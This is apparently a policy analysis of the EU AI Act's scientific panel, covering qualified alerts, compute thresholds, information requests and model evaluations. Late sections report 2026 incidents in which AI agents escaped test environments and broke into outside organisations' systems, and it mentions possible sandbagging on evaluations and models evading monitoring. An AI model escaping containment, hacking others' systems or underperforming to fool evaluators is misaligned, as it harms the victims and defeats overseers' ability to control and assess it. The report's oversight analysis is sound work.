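The rules don't clearly require the Commission to publish alerts. The transparency article of the Implementing Regulation covers the panel's "opinions or recommendations" on its tasks under Article 68, which include alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks. An alert contains the panel's reasoned view, so it could count as an opinion. The regulation also has a general requirement that the panel work "in a transparent manner".

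However, the list of documents to publish does not mention alerts, although the regulation gives them a separate chapter. The secure interface suggests that the drafters expected alerts to contain sensitive material. Even if an alert counts as an opinion, the Commission can withhold it where publication would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". The Commission could probably keep most alerts private without breaking the rules.

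Secrecy is reasonable at first because an alert that describes how to make a model attack hospital software could help attackers, and one that later proves mistaken could unfairly damage a company. Both reasons weaken once the AI Office has closed the alert or the provider has fixed the problem. A short notice with the date, the type of risk and the outcome would reveal little that is dangerous and would let outsiders see whether the AI Office takes the panel seriously.

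Members can't easily fill this gap themselves. They must keep confidential what they learn through the panel, and the Commission can dismiss those who don't. A majority that thought the AI Office had wrongly closed an alert could send another, but its members would risk dismissal if they discussed the details with a journalist.

The Commission's reports on the panel up to 25 November 2026 mention no qualified alert. The panel has probably not issued one, but this isn't certain because alerts may not have to be published.

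### Is a majority the right threshold?

The Implementing Regulation justifies the majority rule by the "possible implications" of an alert for a provider. This concern is reasonable, because a provider could lose customers if they learned that a majority of the EU's official experts suspect its model of being dangerous, even if the AI Office later found nothing wrong. The vote is one of the provider's few protections at this stage, since the provider has no right to put its case to the panel beforehand. If the Commission later brings proceedings for a fine, the provider's right to see the file does not cover the panel's internal documents, though the Commission must share any document that its preliminary findings mention, with confidential parts removed.

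The rule should also make alerts rarer and more credible. If any member could send one, the AI Office might receive dozens, each with a two-week deadline, and Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small. Its staff could dismiss one person's warning as an unusual view, but they would have trouble ignoring a warning from 31 experts with different backgrounds.

The threshold for issuing an alert is high given how little direct effect an alert has. It does not oblige the provider to do anything, and the AI Office can close it within days. Suspicion is enough to justify an alert, but 31 members must vote for it. Their specialisms vary so widely that perhaps only five or ten of them could judge the evidence about a biological risk. The others would have to trust them or abstain, and an abstention counts as a no. Most voters may also be unable to see some of the evidence,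 because only the rapporteur and two contributors have access to information that a provider has supplied at the panel's request.

The other drawback is delay. If the draft takes a week and the vote another week, a month could pass before the AI Office has to decide anything, and its first step might be only a letter asking for documents. That may be acceptable for a risk that grows slowly, but it is too slow for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, since people could make thousands of copies in the first few days.

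Informal contact makes the AI Office less likely to miss a warning. Some of the panel's secretariat are AI Office staff, so a member can raise a problem with them the same day. The Commission also convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of their models. But an informal warning doesn't start a deadline, and the AI Office can leave it unanswered.

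On balance, the majority rule suits alerts in which the panel asks the Commission to reclassify a model, because a few weeks' delay rarely matters and the provider faces lasting new duties. It suits urgent risks less well. For those, the Commission could amend the Implementing Regulation to let a third of the members (20 people) send a provisional alert that lapses unless a majority confirms it within two weeks. The panel could also remove much of the delay without changing the law by writing a 48-hour electronic vote into its rules of procedure.

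## Qualified alerts as a route to designating a systemic-risk model

Most models should enter the systemic-risk class without the panel's help, when the provider finds that training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and notifies the European Commission. Alerts matter for the models this process misses, either because the provider did not notify the Commission or because the model became very capable with less compute.

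### How a model enters the class

A model enters the class automatically on one condition, that it has high-impact capabilities. Otherwise the Commission has to designate it.

Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition or after the provider learns that it will, which can be before the model exists. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission therefore asks providers to estimate their compute before the main training run, when they have to reserve the chips anyway. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting, since any further training adds to the same total. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

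| Route into the class | Who starts it | When the safety duties begin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | The provider | When the model meets the condition |
| Designation after a failure to notify | The Commission | When the model met the condition, so the duties are backdated |
| Designation under Annex XIII, on the Commission's own initiative | The Commission | When the Commission informs the provider |
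| Designation under Annex XIII, after an alert | The panel | When the Commission informs the provider |

The dates matter because a provider that failed to notify has already broken the Act and risks a fine. A provider whose model stayed below the threshold was not required to notify, at least under the guidelines' interpretation of the Act, and its duties start only with the designation decision.

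A provider can argue in its notification that its model should be exempt from the systemic-risk class, but it must show with benchmark results or forecasts that the model doesn't match the most advanced models. Safeguards don't count, because the Commission considers that a risky model with good filters still belongs in the class. The safety duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. If the Commission accepts them, the model leaves the class, but the Commission can still designate it later under Annex XIII. A qualified alert with new test results might prompt it to do so.

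A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII must wait six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, so a provider that thinks the original decision was wrong would have to go to the EU courts. A later request may have a better chance, because the standard rises as the best models improve, and a model that matched them in 2026 could be well behind them by 2028.

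### What Article 55 adds for a designated model

Once a model is designated, its provider must meet the safety duties in Article 55, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. Under the text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the cybersecurity duty covers both the model and its physical infrastructure.

The European Commission interprets these duties as applying throughout a model's lifecycle, from the start of the main training run. It also counts it as a serious incident if someone steals a model's parameters or the model itself copies them out.

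This is awkward for a model that the Commission designates after release. The provider can no longer assess the risks before training, and people may already have downloaded the weights. Article 52 doesn't provide a transition period, so a small company could acquire the full set of duties on the day the Commission notifies it. In practice the AI Office would probably agree a timetable with the provider, since the guidelines include a promise to support companies that are new to the class.

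### A capable model below the threshold

The guidelines give an approximation for the compute used to train some large language models of the dense type, which use all their parameters for every token (a word or part of a word):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 consists of about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

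6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 63% of the threshold. The provider would need almost 24 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines allow an error of 30% in the estimate, but even 30% more compute would bring this model only to 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the provider does not have to notify the Commission.

Outsiders who know roughly what hardware a company used could estimate its training compute, and so test its reported figure, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip and 50% utilisation, this training run would take about 3.5 million chip-hours, or a month on 5,000 chips.

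Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, could make this model much more capable than would be expected from 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Suppose the larger model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It then generates one trillion tokens of worked solutions to train the smaller model. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's provider doesn't have to count any of the 6 × 10^25. It adds only the compute used to generate the solutions, about 10^24 FLOP, and to train on them, about 0.4 × 10^24. This brings the smaller model's total to 7.7 × 10^24, still below the threshold.

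Whether the smaller model passes the threshold depends heavily on how the developers obtained the solutions. If the larger model had written ten trillion tokens and the developers had kept only the best tenth, the compute used to write the discarded text would count too. Writing all ten trillion tokens would take 10^25 FLOP, which would bring the smaller model's total to about 1.7 × 10^25 and put it over the threshold. But if the solutions came from a dataset that anyone can download, the compute used to write them would not count. Two models with identical abilities could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold because one developer discarded more text.

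Training compute also excludes computation done when the model is used. A model can work through a hard problem in a long chain of reasoning, or try it many times and pick the best answer. If the 70-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token reply, it uses about 200 times as much computation on the question. Further training that teaches the model to reason this way does count, because it changes the parameters.

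### The alert the panel might write

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for deciding whether a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces them. The table applies them to the distilled model, using invented figures for its abilities and users.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What the alert might report |
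| --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | 70 billion |
| Quality or size of the training data | 16 trillion tokens, including one trillion of worked solutions from a much larger model |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use | About 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 23% below the threshold |
| Types of input and output | Text, code and images |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Equals three leading models at finding software flaws when it can reason at length; works alone for a day with a browser and a command line |
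| Impact on the EU market through reach, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | 14,000 registered business users |
| Number of registered end users | 3 million |

The annex does not assign weights to the criteria, and the European Commission should make an overall assessment, according to the recital on classification. Parameters and compute count against designation here, so the alert would have to explain why the test results matter more. The panel could cite the Commission's published answers, which describe a model's autonomy or use of tools as factors that "can be decisive" in designation.

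The legal test is relative, so the panel's strongest evidence would be a comparison. The panel should run the same evaluations on this model and on models that are clearly in the class, with the same tools and the same allowance for reasoning. It should also check that the evaluation questions were not in the training data, because a distilled model may have memorised answers from its larger teacher model. A result that appears only when each answer costs hundreds of euros would still be relevant, but it would be weaker evidence of what ordinary users can do.

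The panel would be wise to include evidence of capability in an alert, even if a model has many users. The Act's definition of systemic risk ties it to high-impact capabilities, and a provider could use that definition to challenge a designation based only on the number of users. Article 51 still seems to allow such a designation, since it accepts an equivalent "impact" as an alternative to equivalent capabilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach and considers risks such as bias that grow as more people use a model.

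### Does Article 52 cite the wrong ground?

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model after an alert "pursuant to Article 90(1), point (a)", which is the risk ground. It doesn't mention point (b), the classification ground, even though one would expect an alert about classification to lead to designation.

This reference appears in the official text. It was already in an earlier draft of the Act, which Algolia reproduces, so it isn't a late numbering error. The Commission's guidelines repeat it without comment, and it remains in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

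The reference makes sense on one reading. One of the conditions in Article 51 is a Commission decision, so no model can meet it until the Commission has decided. Read literally, point (b) then covers only models that already have high-impact capabilities. These models belong in the class by law, and if the provider has failed to notify, the Commission can designate them under Article 52(1) instead. Alerts on the risk ground would lead to an assessment against the Annex XIII criteria, while alerts on the classification ground would reveal missing notifications.

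This reading is not very convincing, and a drafting mistake seems more likely. The Annex XIII criteria concern a model's capability and reach, not whether it poses a concrete risk, so an alert on the risk ground may contain little of the evidence the Commission needs. Article 51 also refers to designation after an alert without limiting it to one ground. The reading also fits poorly with the distilled model, which may have high-impact capabilities even though its provider had no duty to notify under the guidelines.

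The mistake has little practical effect. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, and nothing prevents it from using facts it learned from an alert on point (b). To avoid a procedural argument in court, the Commission could state in its decision that it acted on its own initiative. The panel could help by citing both grounds whenever it has evidence for both, as it might for a model that matches the leading models at finding software flaws.

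### An alert that asks only for designation

Another problem is that Article 19 of the Implementing Regulation requires the AI Office to close an alert unless it launches a measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. Designation falls under Article 52, so it isn't one of those measures.

Suppose the panel's file on the distilled model is so complete that the AI Office has no questions for the provider. On a literal reading, the Office would have to close the alert and designate the model separately. The alert would then be recorded as closed without action, even though it had succeeded.

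The wording probably comes from Article 90, which allows the Commission to use the powers in the same section of the Act "for the purpose of assessing the matter". The power to designate is in Article 52, which is in another chapter. Both texts seem to present an alert as the start of an investigation, with any designation coming afterwards. Neither text forbids designation, and artificialintelligenceact.eu describes it as a possible result of an alert.

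The AI Office can avoid the problem by sending the provider an information request first. It will usually want to confirm the training compute and the number of users anyway, and the request is a measure under Article 91, so the alert stays open. This also keeps the panel involved, because its members are guaranteed a role in advising on the listed measures but not on a designation. Adding a few words to Article 19 would also fix the problem.

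### An old threshold and no known designations

By 2025 the Commission had advice on improving the threshold from six studies by 15 outside experts, organised by its Joint Research Centre. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the number regularly. They considered compute the best measure available before a model's release, because providers can estimate it and outsiders can check it. But they warned that the link between compute and capability had weakened, partly because of synthetic data and computation at the time of use.

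Other studies looked for more direct measures of capability. One in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes running models on a varied set of benchmarks and using principal components analysis to reduce the scores to a few numbers. Since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, these numbers can serve as a general measure of capability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* suggests combining a capability test with safety benchmarks, though it describes those benchmarks as still in development.

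Governments mostly wanted a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for an increase to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who later joined the panel, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption that a model above it poses systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law, without reopening the AI Act.

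The Commission has been slow to update the compute threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold as a priority for the year but moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25 FLOP, and no change appears to have followed.

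The threshold is thus too low for the purpose Erben and colleagues recommend, since it covers far more than 20 models, yet it can still miss an efficient model near the frontier. Raising it would fix only the first problem. At 10^26 FLOP, even the 500-billion-parameter model in the example would fall below the threshold, and the Commission would rely more on designation and alerts to find capable models.

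The Commission does not appear to have designated any model by decision so far. This is hard to confirm because the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires it to publish and keep up to date does not seem to be public. The Act allows the Commission to protect trade secrets in the list, but it's hard to see why that would justify withholding every name. Publishing the list would help the panel's members see which capable models were missing before they spent time on an alert.

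### Expert judgement or a fixed number?

The case for expert judgement is strongest after a model is released. Compute is useful before training because there is nothing to test. Once people can use the model, experts can measure its abilities directly, and its training compute matters much less as evidence. The panel is also most likely to hear about a model that the threshold has missed after its release.

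Outside judgement would also reduce the Commission's reliance on providers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on companies' own criteria and internal knowledge. Even the compute figure is the provider's estimate, with a permitted error of 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Some panel members know this subject well. José Hernández-Orallo, for instance, is the first named author on the Joint Research Centre's internal 2024 study of the rules for general-purpose models.

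The objection is that companies need to know which rules apply before they spend the money. A provider can easily estimate training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens, but it can't predict whether 31 experts will suspect that its model matches the most advanced ones, especially since those keep improving. This uncertainty would most affect companies that train efficient models on small budgets, the companies France and Germany want to protect. Benchmarks are also flawed, because developers can train for them and experts can reasonably disagree about which ones matter.

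The Act addresses part of this objection. The panel only raises the question, and the Commission has to justify a designation under public criteria. A designation under Annex XIII also isn't backdated. But the criteria don't specify which tests count or what score would be enough, and the Commission has postponed work that might have clarified them.

A fixed number is still the better trigger for notification, because every provider can apply it in advance. For models below that number, the Commission could publish the benchmarks it would use and the scores that would normally lead to designation, and update them perhaps twice a year. A provider could then run the tests before release and estimate whether its model would be designated. The panel can start on this before any delegated act, because contributing to evaluation methods and benchmarks is already one of its tasks.

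## What information the panel can obtain

A provider usually holds the best evidence about its model's dangers. Its staff can test versions without safety filters, read records of how the model behaves inside the company and see reports of incidents that never became public. The panel can't demand this evidence itself but can ask the European Commission to do so. Otherwise, members must rely on what others publish or volunteer.

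### How a request reaches a provider

*Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. Under paragraph 3, the Commission also "may issue a request for information" on the panel's behalf to the provider of any general-purpose AI model, if the panel's tasks make this necessary and proportionate. Nobody has to suspect the provider of breaking the Act, so in this respect the panel's access is broader than the Commission's own. That could help with ordinary models, which the AI Office can evaluate only to check compliance.

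(Paragraph 3 refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", which actually contains the selection criteria for members. The tasks are in Article 68(3). The slip is still in the July 2026 text, but the meaning is clear enough.)

Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation set out the procedure.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appoint a rapporteur for the task | The Commission, after consulting the chair | None |
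| Authorise the request | At least a third of the members (20 of 60) | None |
| Assess whether it is necessary and proportionate | The AI Office | Two weeks from a complete request |
| Send the request to the provider | The Commission | None |
| Answer | The provider | Set in the request |
| Give access to the answer | The AI Office | None |

The rapporteur has to show that a refusal would prevent them from doing the task, and that they are requesting no more than the task needs. A request for every safety test of a model would probably be too broad, but one for the results of a single cyber evaluation, including the prompts and the tools the model could use, would have a better chance.

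The first point is hard to establish for an alert, because the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk. A rapporteur who already has enough public evidence can write the alert without the documents, so the AI Office could reply that refusing the request would not prevent the alert. A rapporteur with very little evidence would struggle to explain why these particular documents matter. The most convincing request would probably come from a rapporteur who has a worrying result and needs one more fact to interpret it. For example, if the panel suspects that a model's training compute is just over the threshold, it might need the number of training tokens.

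The AI Office must also consider trade secrets. If it finds the request necessary and proportionate, it "may" prepare a request to the provider under Article 16, although a recital uses the stronger "should". If it finds otherwise, it must give reasons, which the rapporteur can use to narrow the request and submit it again.

A request sent to a provider carries the Commission's authority and must specify the information sought, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider can ask for more time, and the Commission must then consider whether a delay would harm the investigation. If the provider gets four weeks to answer, the procedure could easily take two months, and the panel would still have to vote on the alert.

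Only the rapporteur and the contributors can read the answer, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use it only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access at this stage if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk, so the Commission could have the answer to the panel's question while nobody on the panel can read it.

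If a rapporteur obtains test results to help design a benchmark and finds signs of a serious danger in them, using those results in an alert would arguably break the promise to use them only for the stated purpose. The rapporteur could point out the problem to the AI Office, which has the same documents, but a careful rapporteur would name a possible alert as one of the purposes from the start.

### Alerts that members start on their own

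Only an officially appointed rapporteur can ask for information. Members who start an alert on their own have no rapporteur, so they can't ask for information even if all 60 members support them.

The Commission could solve this by appointing one, since alerts are among the panel tasks listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68*. But it doesn't have to, and the Implementing Regulation sets no deadline for the decision and doesn't require the Commission to give reasons if it declines. The Commission can therefore prevent a request without explanation by leaving the post empty, even though the AI Office must justify refusing one.

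The Act seems to call for a more generous rule. Recital 163, as published by the European Commission, presents information requests as a way to equip the panel for its work, including alerts. *Article 68* also requires procedures for "the scientific panel and its members" to ask the AI Office for help, which is broader than one appointed rapporteur. The drafters may have been thinking of the usual case, where the Commission assigns a task and chooses someone to lead it. Or they may have wanted one person to be responsible for confidential material, which would explain why a rapporteur is required but not why members can't choose their own.

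A rapporteur is guaranteed once the AI Office acts on an alert, but that is too late to help because the panel has already voted on the evidence it had.

Members can also try to persuade the AI Office to send its own request, much as the panel that European Commission staff consulted in autumn 2026 contributed questions to requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is simpler because it doesn't need authorisation from 20 members. But the rules on access to answers cover only requests made through the formal procedure, so members depend on the AI Office to share what it receives.

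### Testing a model for the Commission

Documents mostly show what a provider chose to test and record. Finding out what else a model can do requires access to the model itself, which the panel can't request. Under the European Commission's edition of Article 92, the AI Office conducts evaluations after consulting the AI Board, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry them out on its behalf. The Commission's July 2026 regulation on evaluations lets it appoint panel members directly, but it must select other experts through an open call or another formal procedure.

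An evaluation can start with an API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model and receives answers. The Commission can also ask for much deeper access:

- the source code and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it;
- any other access that the provider gives its own employees.

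The Commission can also set minimum technical standards, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. It can require the provider to turn off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) explained why this matters. Outside evaluators can usually only send prompts and read the replies. METR, which tests frontier models, warned in 2025 that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 could have deliberately done badly without METR noticing. Evaluators who can read a model's internal reasoning are more likely to catch this. The power over logging is useful because a provider that could watch the tests could adapt the model to them.

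Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test model versions without safety measures, because those measures can hide dangerous abilities. The final regulation doesn't mention these versions, but employee-level access should normally include them if the provider's own testers use them. Uuk asked for testing periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk, but the regulation sets no minimum period.

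Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check that they have or can use suitable security protocols. This could be an obstacle for an academic without a secure computing environment, unless the AI Office or their university provides one.

Members who accept an appointment to run an evaluation may lose other panel work. The Commission must consider whether the appointment could affect their ability to carry out a current task independently and impartially. If it could, the Commission reassigns the task. For example, a member advising on how to judge cyber evaluations might have to hand over that work before running one, because the advice could affect how the AI Office judges the member's own results. The rule covers only assigned tasks, so it doesn't clearly apply to an alert the member is preparing on their own initiative, or to their vote on one.

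The results of an evaluation go to the Commission. The members who ran the tests must keep sensitive information confidential, so the rest of the panel may learn little from them. An evaluation for systemic risk is also most likely to follow an alert, so the deepest access usually comes after the panel has had to decide whether to issue one.

### What members can learn without these powers

Members can study released models on their own. They can download an open-weight model, retrain it and examine its internals, but with a closed model they usually have the same API access as any paying customer. This could skew alerts towards open models, because strong evidence about them is easier to get, whether or not they are more dangerous.

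Published research and providers' safety reports fill part of the gap. A safety report may describe tests that no outsider could run, but the provider decides what to include. Some providers may also offer panel members access voluntarily, on terms the providers set.

Three members can request a hearing, even without a rapporteur. The panel can't make anyone attend or answer questions. Because participants' names become public, a hearing suits academics and civil society groups better than a company engineer with confidential information to report. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page doesn't mention a hearing.

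Companies that build products on a model may notice problems early. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, notes that these companies receive technical documentation from the provider and know the model better than an average person. They can complain to the AI Office through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A complaint must allege that the provider has breached its duties, so a company can't use the channel just to report a worrying ability in a compliant model. Complainants must also identify themselves. The Commission promises confidentiality, but Uuk warns that many of these companies depend on the provider and may fear worse access, higher prices or the loss of the service.

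The AI Office opened a separate channel for insiders at the end of November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can stay anonymous both when they report and when they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Legal protection against retaliation came later, in August 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted at the launch.

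Complaints and whistleblower reports go to the AI Office, and the panel has no right to see them. The Office could give the panel anonymised summaries and send members' questions to a whistleblower through the inbox.

### Trade secrets and public evidence

The main argument for these limits is that a provider's most sensitive information is valuable to rivals and attackers. Details of a training method could save a competitor months of work, and an unpublished way around a model's safeguards could help a criminal. The panel has 60 members at many institutions, and some may later work for another AI company. All members have signed confidentiality declarations, must follow the Commission's security rules, and remain bound by the EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy after they leave. But the threat of dismissal does little to deter someone whose term is nearly over, and supervising three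 readers is much easier than supervising 60.

The limits on the panel's access may also lead companies to give fuller answers, because a company that expects 60 outsiders to read its reply has a reason to write as little as the law allows. The Commission can fine the company for an incomplete answer, but only if it can tell that something is missing.

One could also argue that the panel doesn't need the documents. An alert requires only suspicion, and the Commission has the powers to investigate it. In its 2025 plan to rely on alerts, reported by Bertuzzi, the Commission must have assumed that public evidence could be enough, since nobody could yet use those powers to make a provider hand over anything else.

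Some dangers leave almost no public trace. If a model evades monitoring inside its developer's own systems, outsiders may not find out until the company reports it. Much of the public evidence also comes from providers. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November 2026, complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and called for the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. With only public evidence, the panel can spot contradictions in such claims but can rarely check them. The AI Office can read the same evidence, so an alert based on it would mostly add expert judgement, which is useful but won't reveal a danger that the provider has kept secret.

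Confidentiality is a good reason to limit who reads a provider's documents, but a much weaker reason to let the Commission decide whether members preparing an alert can ask for them at all. The Commission could promise to appoint a rapporteur whenever, say, five members want help with an alert. The AI Office would still assess every request, and only three people would see the answer. Before the vote, the rapporteur could give the other members a summary cleared by the AI Office, so they have at least some idea of the evidence.

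## The panel's response to the 2026 loss-of-control incidents

The panel's first urgent work concerned incidents in which AI models got into outside organisations' computer systems, mostly while developers were testing the models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each had at least one such incident in 2026. The Commission calls them loss-of-control incidents, which means roughly that a model acted outside the limits its developer had set.

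### The incidents and the first requests

In the earliest known incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in Ruby. Soares writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that OpenAI failed to send the Commission the incident report that the AI Act required, and that the Commission has admitted this.

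The problem became widely known in July, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent, a model that can use tools and act on its own, had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two OpenAI models powered the agent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. On 31 July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. The EU presented a new team of 38 people for the AI Office on the same day, according to McNeil's (2026) *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

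The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers over model providers and the panel's power to send alerts began to apply. In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) links the requests to hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

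The Commission has not named the companies, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed to Reuters that some were Chinese, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

According to Soares, the August requests covered how companies protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission separately contacted providers that had not published a summary of their training data. The questions were general and addressed to the whole industry, and none of the published descriptions mentions a particular incident.

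### The special meeting and the autumn questions

The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as the incidents, the "monitorability" of models, and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same.

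Virkkunen told the panel in opening remarks that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Five days later, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

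The European Commission says the panel helped to write questions for the two companies after the special meeting. These questions may have been in the requests that Euronews described on 14 October, but they would have had to be ready within five days, so a later round seems more likely. Uuk summarised a report of such a round on 24 November, in which the Commission asked both companies for additional information.

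The published accounts give these subjects for the questions about the incidents:

- every instance in which a model breached containment;
- whether and where the incidents affected the EU;
- what the company has since changed in its risk assessment and in its safety and security practices;
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel. The one about monitoring plausibly did, because it matches a subject of the special meeting and doesn't appear in descriptions of the August requests. Asking for every breach is sensible after the unreported incident in May, since a company could otherwise describe only the cases already public.

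The Commission has not announced sending similar questions to Google or Meta. Both may have received the general request in August, but Google disclosed its incident after that request went out.

By early December, the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only the information requests.

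### The panel's first work programme

The panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, was mostly about its longer-term work. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and the priorities on which it wanted scientific input. Members then discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

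Four of these areas closely follow the systemic risks the Commission named when it presented its enforcement team in July. The fifth, evaluations, is a method needed in all the others. The incidents fall under at least three of the five areas, since they involved hacking, a loss of control, and tests that went wrong.

The list has no separate heading for recursive self-improvement, although the panel discussed it in October. It may end up under loss of control. At its 18 November meeting, the AI Board also took stock of incidents and the automation of AI research, and the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, presented the panel's work, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

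The Commission has not published deadlines or planned reports for any of the five areas. Panel members were still deciding what the work should cover almost six months after their appointment, so the panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are its only known contribution to enforcement.

### No alert on record

As of 6 December 2026, no public record shows that the panel has issued or considered a qualified alert about the incidents. The Commission's accounts of the October and November meetings don't mention one, and neither do press reports about the requests and the possible proceedings. No member appears to have said publicly whether the panel discussed issuing one.

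The most likely explanation for the lack of a publicly known alert is that the panel never voted on one. The panel could have sent an alert without the public learning of it, but the Commission has publicised the panel's much smaller contribution of questions, and it would probably have wanted to mention that a majority of the panel's experts supported action.

### Would the incidents have justified an alert?

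If the models counted as general-purpose AI models under the Act, which is disputed for models under test, the companies' disclosures would probably have met the risk ground for an alert. The panel could have cited an actual case of a model breaking into someone's systems instead of having to argue that this might happen.

The OpenAI incident makes the strongest case, since the agent escaped its test environment before it attacked Hugging Face. The Google incident makes a weaker case because the Gemini model apparently mistook the three companies' systems for part of the exercise. Google could therefore argue that the test was badly designed and that the model was not the source of the risk. This defence is incomplete, because a model that can't tell a real company from a practice target could make the same mistake when a customer uses it.

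It is less certain that the risk was at EU level. Three civil society groups claimed in an open letter, which Uuk summarised, that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. The Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about this in the autumn. But the panel would not need to identify a European victim, because the ground concerns risk as well as past harm. A model with these tendencies could do damage in many member states if companies across the EU used it.

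Timing could be a bigger problem. Article 90 requires that a model "poses" a risk, in the present tense. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem or replaced the model. The panel would then need evidence about the replacement.

An alert on the classification ground would have added little. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their leading models with far more than 10^25 FLOP, so these models should already be in the systemic-risk class. Such an alert would make sense only if an incident revealed a powerful model that the company had not reported to the Commission.

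### What an alert would have added

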